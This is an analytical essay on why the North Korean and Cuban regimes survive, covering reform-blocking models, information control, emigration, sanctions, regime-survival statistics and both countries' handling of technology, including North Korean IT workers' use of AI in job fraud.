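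A foreign threat can change his mind if higher output makes a country harder to invade, as Acemoglu and Robinson assume. Suppose the ruler in between has a two-in-three chance of avoiding invasion if he blocks the reform, and that 20% more output raises this to 80%. Blocking is now worth 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 and reforming is worth 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.67, so he reforms. They think something like this happened in Russia, where the tsars resisted even railways until they lost the Crimean War. Industry then brought the kind of unrest the tsars had feared to the cities and led to the revolution of 1905.

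Rent has the opposite effect. If half of a ruler's income comes from a patron, a reform that enlarges the economy by 20% raises his total income by only 10%. The ruler in between, who had a close decision even without the threat of invasion, now compares 0.90 with 1.1 × 0.70 = 0.77, so blocking is clearly better. Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind the rents that Russian and Austrian nobles drew from peasants on their estates, but cheap Soviet oil would have the same effect.

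Reform can weaken a ruler by enriching people outside his coalition. It can also make threats harder to predict. Suppose two of a country's ten regions are rebellious. If the ruler knows which two, he can send half his troops to each. If a new industry then moves people and money around, he may no longer know where the next revolt will start. He would then have to send a tenth of his troops to every region.

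The model is easier to apply to the past than to test. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British landowners were secure enough to tolerate factories and that the Russian and Austrian elites were not, but they admit that such interpretations are speculative. Nobody measured μ in 1850, so a historian may infer that a ruler was insecure from the same blocking that insecurity is supposed to explain. The model also predicts less blocking where workers are well educated, because they gain more from modern industry. Cuba has an educated workforce, yet its government has often blocked private business, though it has earned rent from educated people by sending doctors abroad.

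### Why North Korea can't copy China

The Kim family has informers and guard units, but it may be as secure as the entrenched ruler in the table only because North Korea is closed. Reform could therefore threaten the family, though it would not threaten the entrenched ruler. Lankov argues in *The Big Fears of a Small Dictatorship* that China could open up because it had no equivalent of South Korea. Chinese people who learned how well Germans or Japanese lived could attribute the difference to history and culture, and Taiwan was too small to take over the mainland. South Korea belongs to the same nation as the North and has about twice as many people. North Koreans who saw how southerners lived would ask who had let the North fall so far behind, and many would conclude that the quickest way to catch up was to join the South.

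The northern elite would lose everything in such a union. Soviet officials did rather well after the Soviet Union collapsed because they had the education, connections and control of state property to become businessmen or democratic politicians. Lankov thinks North Korean officials have no such prospect. A unified Korea would have little use for a professor of the ruling ideology or an engineer who runs a factory on seventy-year-old Soviet equipment, and some officials might face trial. He estimates that probably hundreds of thousands of people are in this position. In the model's terms, opening the country would leave the regime with a small μ, while γ is very large.

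Seeing what an ordinary family in Seoul eats could threaten the North Korean regime more than hearing that southerners are richer. The regime's propagandists already admit that the South is richer, and the regime has survived. But a North Korean who hears this from a propagandist also hears why it is to Kim Jong Il's credit.

Lankov writes that from 2012 to 2018 Kim Jong Un's government copied Chinese reforms of the 1980s without admitting it, and that the economy improved. After 2019 the government began to reverse these reforms. By then, rivalry with the United States had made China willing to supply fuel, food and fertiliser without political conditions. Lankov thinks this support let Kim act on his fear of a new class of businesspeople. The model also predicts this, since more rent makes blocking more attractive. However, Chinese aid may not have been the main cause of the reversal. Kim's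 talks with Donald Trump about lifting sanctions also failed in 2019, and Covid gave him a reason to close the border a year later.

Nuclear weapons remove much of the pressure to modernise that defeat in the Crimean War put on the tsars. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, a ruler modernises because a poor country is easy to invade. Nuclear weapons deter invaders however poor the country is, so Kim could get by with importing selected weapons technology and leave the rest of the economy alone. Lankov thinks North Korea's leadership took particular note of Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions and fell eight years later, after Western powers intervened.

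### What Pyongyang learned from the Soviet collapse

North Korean writers blamed the fall of the Soviet Union on foreign ideas, according to *Saving Socialism* (Young, 2026), a study in the Texas National Security Review that draws on North Korean newspapers, books and speeches. Western historians mostly blame the Soviet economy. A North Korean state media article from 1999 claimed that the Soviet bloc had been strong enough militarily and economically, but had let in "imperialist ideological and cultural poisoning". It called for a "mosquito net" across all of society to keep such influences out.

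North Korean writers also complained that the Soviet army had neglected political education and so failed to save the party. They presented succession within the Kim family as protection against a Korean Gorbachev. The Soviet collapse also convinced the leadership that it needed its own nuclear deterrent, because it could no longer count on Moscow's.

Propaganda articles are weak evidence of what leaders believe. Kim Il Sung had been grooming his son to succeed him since the 1970s, so the Soviet collapse gave the regime a justification for a decision it had already made. The articles do show what officials had to repeat, and an official who has spent years denouncing foreign influence can't easily propose letting in foreign companies.

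China's leaders drew a similar lesson. In 2006 a state think tank made a film for party officials that blamed Gorbachev for betraying Leninism, and in 2012 Xi Jinping told officials that the Soviet party fell partly because its members' beliefs had wavered. Yet China kept trading with the whole world, so a regime can fear foreign ideas without closing its economy. The existence of South Korea better explains why the Kims went further.

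### How North Korea keeps information out

North Korea began isolating its people in the 1960s, when the South was still poor. According to Lankov, the government was then mostly worried about the Soviet Union, whose leaders had denounced Stalin. It kept non-technical foreign books, including Chinese and Soviet ones, in closed collections that people could use only with the security services' permission. South Korea became its main concern later.

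Owning a radio that can tune freely has been a crime in North Korea since the late 1960s. Legal radios pick up only state stations. Many North Koreans own second-hand computers from China, which must run a government version of Linux that restricts access to any file without an electronic signature. Only state agencies can issue these signatures, so someone who gets hold of a South Korean film on a USB stick can't play it or copy it for a friend on a computer running this system. The police keep a register of computers and check them from time to time.

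Most smuggled films and radios came over the 1,400-kilometre border with China, which was almost unguarded until the early 2010s. By 2013 China had put up barriers along its side. Between 2011 and 2022 North Korea built two lines of wire fence along its side and added cameras and motion sensors. Lankov thinks this has effectively stopped smuggling and illegal migration.

A law that North Korea adopted in December 2020 allows sentences of five to fifteen years in a labour camp for watching South Korean films or television, and death sentences for distributing them.

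The controls can protect the regime without stopping every film. In Granovetter's model of protest, people act on what they think others will do. A woman who has secretly watched a South Korean drama doesn't know whether her neighbours have seen it too, and asking them would be a serious risk. Harsh penalties keep people from discussing what they know, even when many know it.

### Why Cuba opens its economy and then retreats

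Cuba's government has usually allowed markets when it was short of money and restricted them later. Fidel Castro closed the farmers' markets in 1986, saying they encouraged a bourgeois mentality. His brother Raúl announced their return in September 1994, the month after the riot on Havana's waterfront, and called food the country's highest "economic, political and military priority". *Emigration and Regime Stability* (Hoffmann, 2005) notes that by 1996, with the economy growing again, the government was tightening its control over society and the media.

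The cycle has continued since. Raúl Castro expanded self-employment after 2010, but his government stopped issuing many kinds of business licence in 2017. Díaz-Canel's government legalised small and medium-sized private companies in 2021, and the 176 measures of June 2026 are the latest opening.

Rent explains some of these changes but not all. Cuba stopped shops from accepting dollars in 2004, once Venezuelan oil was arriving, and it is opening up now that the oil has gone. But Castro closed the farmers' markets in 1986, when Soviet aid was already falling. He may have believed that markets were wrong, a motive that is not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

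Cuba has also opened its economy in ways that strengthen the state. Hoffmann calls it a "gatekeeper state", a term from the political scientist Javier Corrales. In the 1990s the government allowed dollars and foreign hotel companies but decided who got the jobs that brought in dollars, such as waiting tables in a hotel, where tips could exceed a surgeon's salary. This brought in money and gave officials a new favour to hand out. A farmer who sells his own tomatoes to his neighbours earns the state much less and doesn't depend on it, which may be why Cuban governments have been more welcoming to foreign hotel chains than to private farm sales.

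### When emigration protects a regime

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a company or a government gets worse, people can leave, which he called "exit", or complain, which he called "voice". He thought that easier exit usually means less voice, and that governments sometimes exploit this by encouraging their critics to emigrate. He gave Castro's Cuba as an example.

About 230,000 Cubans, mostly from the middle and upper classes, left for the United States between 1959 and 1962, and another 330,000 between 1965 and 1973. In 1980 more than 120,000 left through the port of Mariel in five months. A much smaller group left by raft in 1994.

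The present wave is much larger than all of these combined. Cuba's official population fell from 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to 9.7 million at the end of 2024. If the independent demographers who put it below 8 million are right, the island has lost more than 3 million people since the end of 2021. Most of the loss is from emigration, though deaths also exceed births.

A government can stop a protest from growing by letting its angriest citizens emigrate, much as it could by arresting the second of Granovetter's ten neighbours. It also avoids paying to imprison them, and they may send money home. But workers and young parents leave too, so Cuba has fewer people to support its pensioners.

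East Germany shows how emigration can bring a government down. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) returned to his theory of exit (leaving) and voice (protest) because the two had grown together there. The Berlin Wall, built in 1961, had discouraged protest as well as escape, since a government willing to cut a city in half would clearly use force on a crowd. In 1989 Hungary and Czechoslovakia let East Germans through to the West. When their government couldn't stop them, people inferred that it might not be able to stop protests either.

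Emigration is usually private, but in 1989 East Germans who wanted to leave gathered at railway stations, embassies and border crossings, where everyone could see how many there were. Their protests encouraged people who wanted to stay and change the country to demonstrate too. The leaders disagreed about whether to use force. On 9 November officials announced new travel rules so confusingly that crowds went to the Berlin checkpoints and demanded to cross. The officer in charge of one checkpoint couldn't get clear orders and opened the barrier shortly before midnight, and members of the ruling Politburo found out when they woke up.

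Hoffmann argues that control over exit matters more to a regime than the number of people who leave. In August 1994 Castro broke up the waterfront protest before he let the rafters go, so that decision did not look like weakness. The rafters' arrival also put pressure on Washington, and in September the United States agreed to issue at least 20,000 immigration visas a year, up from about 1,000, and to stop admitting Cubans its coastguard picked up at sea. Castro then closed the sea border again. He had regained control over emigration and secured a legal way out for many more people who wanted to leave.

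*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) also treats East Germany as an exception to the usual pattern, but North Korea could well follow the same course. South Korea regards North Koreans as its own citizens, as West Germany did East Germans, so a North Korean who reached the South could stay. If Kim opened the border, he might lose much of his population and then his state. Cuba doesn't face the same danger, because emigration to Florida can't lead to a merger between the two.

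The Cuban government now has less control over emigration than Hoffmann described. It abolished exit permits in 2013, and since January 2025 the Trump administration has shut most of the legal routes into the United States. If people protest more when they cannot leave, as Hirschman first argued, closing those routes should lead to more protest, and Cuba did have a record number of street protests in June 2026. But people would probably have protested anyway over power cuts lasting several days, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of legal routes out contributed.

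### Isolation that rulers chose and isolation that others imposed

The governments of North Korea and Cuba both blame foreign enemies for their isolation, and they are partly right. The restrictions that would remain if every foreign government lifted its sanctions are, roughly, the ones the rulers impose themselves.

In North Korea, most of the restrictions on ordinary people would remain if sanctions were lifted. The government banned radios that could be tuned to any station almost forty years before the United Nations first imposed sanctions in 2006. The sanctions do limit what the state can buy and sell, and Kim Jong Un has tried to get them lifted because he wants to export goods such as coal, but he still wants to keep out foreign newspapers.

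Foreign governments have imposed much of Cuba's isolation, including the loss of American trade and loans and the oil cutoff of 2026. But the Cuban government itself closed farmers' markets, refused business licences and made citizens ask for permission to travel, none of which the embargo required.

The American embargo also helps the Cuban government justify some of its own restrictions. Hoffmann notes that the embargo supports the government's claim to be defending a besieged fortress. Cuban exiles' strong influence on American policy makes it easier for the government to portray critics on the island as allies of a foreign power.

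### Do sanctions weaken dictators?

Sanctions lower R, the income under the ruler's control, so they ought to make a regime less secure. In *Dealing with tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tested this on sanctions between 1960 and 1997. They found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power. These dictators have no strong party or army to answer to and rule through their own patronage, relying heavily on foreign aid and trade taxes to pay for it. Sanctions did little to unseat the leaders of one-party and military regimes, which tended to raise more tax at home and spend more on rewarding supporters and repressing opponents.

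Cuba fits this finding, since its ruling party has outlasted more than sixty years of American sanctions. North Korea is harder to explain. In an article for general readers, Wright and Escribà-Folch list it among the personalist dictatorships, so sanctions should have put Kim Jong Un at risk. Yet he stayed in power even though his country's foreign income fell by more than half between 2011 and 2021. He has a disciplined ruling party, which most personalist rulers lack, and China kept supplying him. The study estimates only how sanctions change a leader's chances of staying in power, so Kim's survival doesn't refute it.

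The study is about leaders, and a regime can outlast its leader. Its results are also hard to apply to Cuba in 2026, because most of the sanctions Escribà-Folch and Wright studied left the target free to buy elsewhere, while the United States is now trying to stop other countries from supplying Cuba with oil.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that when a ruler blocks growth because he fears independent businesspeople, sanctions can also entrench him by ruining them. The Trump administration is trying to avoid this by letting American companies sell fuel to private Cuban firms but not to the state. The policy could create the kind of rivals that Castro feared when he closed the farmers' markets, unless officials keep the trade in the hands of people they trust.

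## How common is such survival, and which similar regimes fell?

East Germany had a generous patron, a fortified border and a secret police force of about 90,000 full-time staff, who ran some 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Its regime still collapsed within weeks in the autumn of 1989. Patrons, informers and closed borders therefore don't guarantee survival, though someone who studied only North Korea and Cuba might conclude that they do.

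### How long autocracies last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, who also studied oil and dictators' survival, listed regime failures in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They count a government as autocratic if its leader took power without a reasonably fair election, or won one and then restricted competition in the next. They also include governments under which the army bans popular parties or dictates important policies.

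In their data, a regime ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when someone removes the rulers by force and governs by different rules, or when the rulers themselves change the rules about who can lead. A new dictator from the same inner circle does not count as a new regime. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his circle, took over and the regime continued.

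The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes, in which the officer corps governs collectively, and personalist regimes, in which a single dictator decides, had a median of eight. Party regimes and monarchies last much longer, about as long as a typical unbroken stretch of autocracy, which has a median length of 23 years in one common data set. Around 13% of military regimes fall each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies, though the monarchy figure is based on only 19 cases.

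North Korea's regime has lasted 78 years and Cuba's almost 68, each about five times as long as the median regime that has ended. North Korea is even more unusual if it is a personalist dictatorship, as Wright has classified it elsewhere.

Coups, uprisings, rebellions and invasions ended more than 60% of the party regimes that fell, and more than 80% of the personalist dictatorships. More than half of all breakdowns led to another autocracy, and only 27% of leaders in those cases avoided exile, prison and violent death, compared with 60% of those whose regime gave way to democracy. Personalist dictators did worse whichever kind of regime followed, so they have good reason to fight on when a military ruler might negotiate.

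The regimes most similar to North Korea's and Cuba's are the other communist ones. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988. Five of these countries soon ceased to exist, Afghanistan broke up among warlords, and five became democracies. The regimes in the other five, China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba, survived. China and Vietnam then grew very fast but North Korea and Cuba did not, so rapid growth can't be what the survivors had in common. The 16 cases are hardly independent, though, because the Soviet Union's retreat contributed to most of the failures.

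### How much could be luck?

Suppose that a regime has a 2% risk of falling each year, however old it gets. Its chance of surviving one year is 0.98, and its chance of surviving 50 years is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

Out of 30 such regimes, about 11 would still be in power after 50 years, even though all 30 had always faced the same risk of falling. Defectors from those 11 would tell a researcher about informers, purges and gifts of imported cars, but the researcher would hear the same about the other 19.

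The average autocracy is less secure than this. Of the 280 regimes in the data, 226 had fallen by 2010, over a combined 4,587 years of rule. That is a risk of 4.9% a year. If every regime faced that risk, half would fall within 14 years, which matches the actual median length of rule.

| Yearly risk of falling | Roughly the risk for | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 78 years |
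|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Military regimes | 50% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | All autocracies | 77% | 8% | 2% |
| 2% | Monarchies | 90% | 36% | 21% |

A regime with average risk would therefore have a one-in-fifty chance of lasting as long as North Korea's has. Among hundreds of regimes, a few would last that long, provided they started early enough.

Regimes differ in how sturdy they are, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. If 80 of 100 new regimes were fragile, with an 8% risk of falling each year, and the other 20 were sturdy, with a 1% risk, about one fragile regime and 12 sturdy ones would remain after 50 years. North Korea and Cuba's long survival is therefore good evidence that they are sturdier than most regimes. The inference about AI depends on other rulers being able to do the same, and their survival is poor evidence for that.

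### Slow decline and sudden shocks

Adam Przeworski and three co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that Przeworski's team, like most early researchers on oil, counted only transitions to democracy, so they think the study instead shows that crises do not make democracy more likely.

Some evidence counts against even that narrower claim. In 2011 the economists Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone studied droughts in sub-Saharan Africa, which reduce farm incomes regardless of politics. They estimated that a temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. One possible reason is that people lose less income by protesting in a year when they earn little.

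The estimate probably doesn't apply to very large shocks or to very strong police states. Cuba lost about a third of its output in the early 1990s. Extended in a straight line, the estimate would imply a rise of more than 40 percentage points in Cuba's chance of becoming a democracy, yet Castro stayed in power. During the famine, North Koreans were too busy finding food to protest, so extreme poverty may leave people less time for politics.

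Military rulers are more likely than other autocrats to negotiate their exit from power, perhaps because officers can return to the barracks and keep their careers, an option party leaders lack.

None of this research directly tests the effect of slow relative decline. It measures changes in a country's own income. A country that grows by 0.6% a year, as Cuba did on average for six decades, may show no crisis by that measure even while nearly every other country overtakes it. The long survival of North Korea and Cuba suggests that falling behind other countries rarely leads ordinary people to revolt.

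Relative decline can still bring a regime down by changing what its leaders do. In the early 1980s, the Soviet economy was still growing, though slowly, and no mass protests threatened the government. Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms largely because he thought the country was falling too far behind the West. The reforms weakened the party's control, and the economy then fell into crisis. Gorbachev also decided that the Soviet Union could no longer afford to hold Eastern Europe by force, so its slow decline led to a sudden crisis for the East German regime.

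### Four regimes that fell

**East Germany** fell after it lost Soviet protection. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising there in 1953, and hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were stationed in the country in 1989. But Gorbachev made clear that they would stay in their barracks. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces, who had prepared to stop them, let them pass. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, and the border opened in November.

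East Germany's economy was in trouble, but less than North Korea's or Cuba's would soon be. At the end of October, East German planners warned the Politburo that merely stopping the growth of foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25–30% in 1990, which they thought would make the country ungovernable. Cuba remained governable when its output fell by about that much a few years later. The income gap between East and West Germany was also far smaller than the one between North and South Korea, so the size of the gap can't explain why the East German regime fell while North Korea's survived.

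**Romania** had been without Soviet troops since 1958. Nicolae Ceaușescu kept his distance from Moscow and built a cult of personality partly inspired by a visit to Pyongyang. In the 1980s he decided to repay all of Romania's foreign debt, and he exported food while Romanians queued for rations and lived in unheated flats. By the spring of 1989 he had repaid nearly all of it.

Romania's regime fell when the army stopped defending it. Soldiers fired on protesters in Timișoara in mid-December 1989. On 21 December, a crowd the party had assembled in Bucharest began to boo Ceaușescu during a live television broadcast. The defence minister died the next morning, apparently by suicide, and army units began to change sides. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter, and soldiers executed him and his wife by firing squad on Christmas Day.

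Ceaușescu had favoured his secret police over the army and used conscripts as cheap labour on farms and building sites. He had repaid foreign banks but given his soldiers little reason to defend him. A few years later, Kim Jong Il instead left North Korea's old foreign debts unpaid and fed the army first.

**Albania** was the most isolated country in Europe. Its communist partisans took power in 1944 largely by their own efforts, so it had the revolutionary origin that Levitsky and Way associate with durability. Its leader, Enver Hoxha, fell out with Yugoslavia, then the Soviet Union, then China, which cut off aid in 1978. The regime survived for more than a decade after that without a patron. When Hoxha died in 1985, his chosen successor, Ramiz Alia, took over without trouble.

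Alia then lost control of emigration. In July 1990 thousands of Albanians forced their way into foreign embassies in Tirana, and the government let them leave the country. Students protested that December, and Alia legalised opposition parties. In February 1991 a crowd pulled down Hoxha's statue in central Tirana, and the next month more than 20,000 people crossed to Italy on commandeered ships. The communists won an election that spring but lost the next one in 1992. By then Albanians had watched the rest of communist Europe fall, many of them on Italian television they could pick up at home.

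**Syria** under the Assad family resembled North Korea in several ways. Hafez al-Assad took power in 1970, filled key commands with members of his religious minority and left the presidency to his son Bashar in 2000. The regime nearly fell in the civil war that began in 2011, but Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, Russia rescued it. Most of the fighting had stopped by 2020, and in 2023 the Arab League readmitted Syria, apparently because its members expected Assad to stay in power.

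By late 2024, all three of Assad's protectors were weaker or busy elsewhere. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders. Rebels attacked Aleppo on 27 November, and the Syrian army abandoned one city after another. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but fled to Moscow four days later.

The Syrian economy had shrunk by more than half since 2010, and Assad had let an ordinary soldier's pay fall to a few tens of dollars a month. His inner circle was still well paid, with his relatives and associates making large sums from captagon, an illegal stimulant. The regime survived with badly paid soldiers while foreigners did much of its fighting. When they stopped, Assad's own army was too weak to keep him in power.

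In all four countries the armed forces ultimately failed to defend the rulers. This alone explains little, since a regime whose soldiers would still fight for it would probably not have fallen. The reasons for this failure explain more. East German officers knew that Moscow would not back them, Romanian soldiers owed Ceaușescu little, and Syria's army had come to depend on foreign forces. Albania's leaders chose concessions over a massacre. None of the four regimes fell because of a succession struggle.

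North Korea in the 1990s had lost Soviet trade, but it had never needed Soviet troops to control its people, and its army was still fed. Its neighbours also mattered. Hungary had let East Germans through to the West, but North Koreans who crossed into China risked being arrested and sent back, because the Chinese government wanted the Kim regime to survive.

### Eritrea and Turkmenistan

Two newer regimes have lasted in similar ways without a communist patron. One is **Eritrea**, on the Red Sea, which Isaias Afwerki has ruled since his guerrillas won its independence from Ethiopia in 1991. He has never held a national election. The government makes many citizens spend years in the army or on state projects for very little pay. It collects a 2% income tax from Eritreans abroad and a share of what foreign companies earn from mining. Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them young, have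 left.

**Turkmenistan** sells natural gas, mostly to China. Its first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, renamed months of the year after himself and his mother. He had prepared no successor when he died suddenly in December 2006. The constitution named the speaker of parliament as interim president, but the security services arrested him, and the health minister, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, took over. Insiders settled the succession within hours, even though an unprepared succession is dangerous, as Byman and Lind warned about North Korea. Berdimuhamedow passed the presidency to his son in 2022.

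The regimes in Eritrea and Turkmenistan are both about 35 years old. At a constant 2% risk of falling each year, a regime has a 49% chance of lasting that long, so their survival is less remarkable than that of North Korea and Cuba. It does show that gas exports or money sent home by emigrants can replace Soviet subsidies.

### Why forecasts of collapse go wrong

People have been predicting the end of the North Korean regime since the Soviet Union stopped supporting it, and Byman and Lind collect some of these forecasts. In 1997 General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, said the country would "disintegrate". The same year, a team of American government and outside experts predicted collapse within five years. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, warned in 2000 that sudden change "could come at any time". In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, described North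 Korea as "teetering on the edge of economic collapse".

Only the experts' forecast is precise enough to test. Luck gave no date in the quoted passage. Tenet's warning would have been true of almost any dictatorship in any year. Wolfowitz was talking about the economy, and North Korea's rulers had already survived an economic collapse.

The five-year forecast was bolder than it may have seemed. A regime is more likely than not to fall within five years only if its risk is at least about 13% a year, which is the rate for military regimes, the least stable type for which Geddes and her colleagues give a figure. North Korea was a party regime that had already lasted almost half a century. Its chance of falling within five years was 23% at the average risk for all autocracies, and just under 10% at a risk of 2% a year. A famine was a good reason to raise these figures, but to make their forecast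 the experts had to think it made the regime several times more likely to fall than usual.

Perhaps they also focused too much on how badly North Koreans were living and too little on who still had food. Many American officials made a similar mistake about Iraq when they expected Saddam Hussein to fall after his defeat in 1991. He stayed in power for another 12 years, until an American invasion removed him.

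Predictions that Cuba's regime would fall have also failed. The journalist Andrés Oppenheimer published a book called *Castro's Final Hour* in 1992, but Castro stayed in office for another 16 years and then handed power to his brother.

Confident predictions of survival have been no more reliable. In January 1989 Honecker said the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. Someone who predicted every January that the East German regime would last another year would have been right 39 times in a row before being wrong in 1989. The same prediction has been right about North Korea for 78 years, but that record would look the same even if the regime were about to fall.

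A better forecast starts with the yearly risk for similar regimes and adjusts it for what has changed. Cuba's situation changed greatly in January 2026. After Venezuelan oil stopped arriving, bne IntelliNews' *Cuban economy is three weeks from collapse without new oil supplies* predicted collapse in less than a month without new supplies. In March, AP's *As US pressure grows for leadership change in Cuba* (2026) reported that some experts doubted Díaz-Canel would finish the two years left in his term. The economy has since shrunk badly, but Díaz-Canel and the regime were still in power in December.

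On 12 November, The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026) reported that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave Díaz-Canel a 4% chance of leaving the party's top post by the end of the year, seven weeks later. If that risk held for a whole year, it would come to about 26%, roughly five times the average risk for an autocratic regime. The price may be somewhat too high, since bettors often overpay for long shots, and the contract also pays out if Díaz-Canel is detained or unable to serve.

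The bet also concerns Díaz-Canel himself, whose departure might not end the regime. Since the Second World War, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies have also ended the regime. One possible replacement is Óscar Pérez-Oliva Fraga, the deputy prime minister and Raúl Castro's great-nephew. Sebastián Arcos, a Cuba specialist at Florida International University, told AP that another Castro as president would probably change little because the military holds the real power.

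## Have these regimes actually refused new technology?

North Korea and Cuba can only show that rulers are able to refuse AI if these two regimes have already refused some comparable technology. Going without a technology because they can't afford it doesn't count as refusing it. Cuban farmers went back to oxen in the 1990s because they had no diesel for their tractors, and North Korean engineers run factories on seventy-year-old Soviet equipment largely because new machines cost foreign currency. Both governments have also put scarce money into a few advanced technologies, which in North Korea now include AI.

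### How a poor country built long-range missiles

North Korea began with weapons designs that needed few imports. Its main plutonium reactor, which started up at Yongbyon in 1986, resembles a British type from the 1950s whose details were public. It needs natural uranium and a lot of graphite, both of which North Korea mines. North Korean engineers also copied Soviet Scud missiles that the country got from Egypt around 1980. North Korea sold copies to Iran and other countries, which helped pay for the next models.

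North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, less than ten years after the famine. By the end of 2017 it had carried out six tests and flown a missile with the range to reach the American mainland. In 2023 it flew a long-range solid-fuel missile, which crews can launch faster because they don't have to fuel it first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads.

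North Korea builds nuclear warheads but still sends schoolchildren to transplant rice. A ruler can develop such weapons in a poor economy because the programme needs only thousands of engineers, and he can give them first claim on electricity, imported parts and food. He can't raise harvests the same way, because farmers all over the country would need fertiliser, fuel and a reason to work harder, which usually means letting them sell what they grow.

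Outsiders can check much of what North Korea claims about these weapons, because seismometers can detect nuclear tests and radar can track missiles. In March 2022, state media announced the flight of a huge new missile, but South Korea's military concluded that it was an older model. Claims about software are much harder to check.

### Phones that work for the state

North Korea banned mobile phones in 2004, two years after opening a network. The ban came a few weeks after a huge explosion at Ryongchon railway station, which Kim Jong Il's train had passed through hours earlier. According to rumour, someone had used a phone to set off a bomb. The ban lasted about four and a half years, until the government opened a new network with the Egyptian company Orascom in December 2008. Outside estimates now put subscriptions at more than six million, in a country of 26 million people.

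By then the government had found ways to make phones safer for itself. Ordinary subscribers can't call abroad or reach the internet, but they can use a closed national network of approved sites. Phones have the same electronic-signature check as the computers Lankov describes, and they take screenshots that the owner can't delete. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of the country and found that it took a screenshot every five minutes. When someone typed the ordinary name for South Korea, the phone replaced it with "puppet state".

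People can still use phones to share information, and traders use them to compare prices between towns. The state also benefits, since it sells the handsets and can listen to the calls. It had feared phones but accepted them once it could control how people used them.

### Hackers and fake employees

North Korea's government keeps most of its citizens off the internet but trains thousands of others to work on it. Many of its hackers belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence agency. They steal secrets and cryptocurrency by sending emails with malicious attachments, posing as recruiters or planting harmful code in software that other people use. A separate group of programmers gets remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and hands most of the pay to the state.

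AI has made these fake employees easier to produce. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from the American AI company Anthropic, describes an investigation of accounts in which North Korean workers asked its model Claude to invent their work history, coach them for interviews, write their code and explain a simple remark about a picnic. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was other programming, 10% was preparing for interviews and 3% was work on servers. Around 80% of the use looked like the activity of someone who already had a job.

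Anthropic concludes that these workers couldn't write basic code or a professional email without help. The need for years of training at elite universities used to limit how many workers the regime could send out, and AI seems to have loosened that limit. But Anthropic only saw the accounts it identified, and better programmers may need Claude less or hide better. Because Anthropic sells Claude, it may also overstate how much people depend on it.

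Other investigators have found similar methods. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes a worker who copied the live subtitles of a job interview into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in him that day, all for jobs developing AI. Workers began using faked faces and voices more often in the second half of 2025. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *개발자 지원합니다”···알고보니 북한 IT 인력의 위장 취업* reports that Group-IB, a security firm in Singapore, found a store of ready-made identities with forged documents, application templates and AI-written answers. The firm traced the activity to at least 2021, before such AI tools were widely available, so AI improved a fraud that already worked.

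Relying on an American company's model is risky for North Korea because the company can cut off access. Anthropic banned the workers' accounts. In October 2024, its automated checks had also caught a group of North Korean hackers who opened four accounts. The checks blocked two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending any requests.

Models that run on the user's own computer avoid this problem. Raj reports in *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools to automate cyberattacks* that Genians, a South Korean security firm, examined infrastructure linked to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, and found programs for running such models. These programs would let the group search stolen documents without showing them to a foreign company. Genians also found tools for building AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Reuters could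 not verify the findings, and having the tools doesn't prove that Kimsuky has used them to automate an attack.

The fake employees are the closest known case of AI delegation in North Korea. A worker who can't read the code Claude writes can't check it, so he has delegated the decisions in his job to Claude. But those decisions belong to his employer in Florida or Sydney, and officials in Pyongyang still decide where he applies and what happens to his pay.

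### State research and the drones Kim Jong Un inspects

North Korean computer scientists were working on AI long before the present boom. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces this work back to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go. The Star's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024) reports that the study, by Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, also found more recent work on responding to Covid-19, keeping nuclear reactors safe, simulating battles and watching the population.

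For a later 38 North study, *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Kim searched for North Korean research from 2017 to 2023 using about 800 keywords. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* reports that North Korean scientists kept working with foreign colleagues on AI throughout the period, despite an international ban on scientific collaboration. Some of the papers Kim found may have little to do with AI, because the keywords included standard statistical methods. And a published paper on surveillance shows that someone studied it, not that North Korea has a working camera network.

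North Korea can't legally import the chips that large models need. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* says the country uses older or smuggled chips, adapts its software to run on them, and isn't yet using AI surveillance to its full potential. 38 North says the Reconnaissance General Bureau is setting up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers. Some of North Korea's fake employees look for jobs at AI companies, where they can learn the work and steal from their employers.

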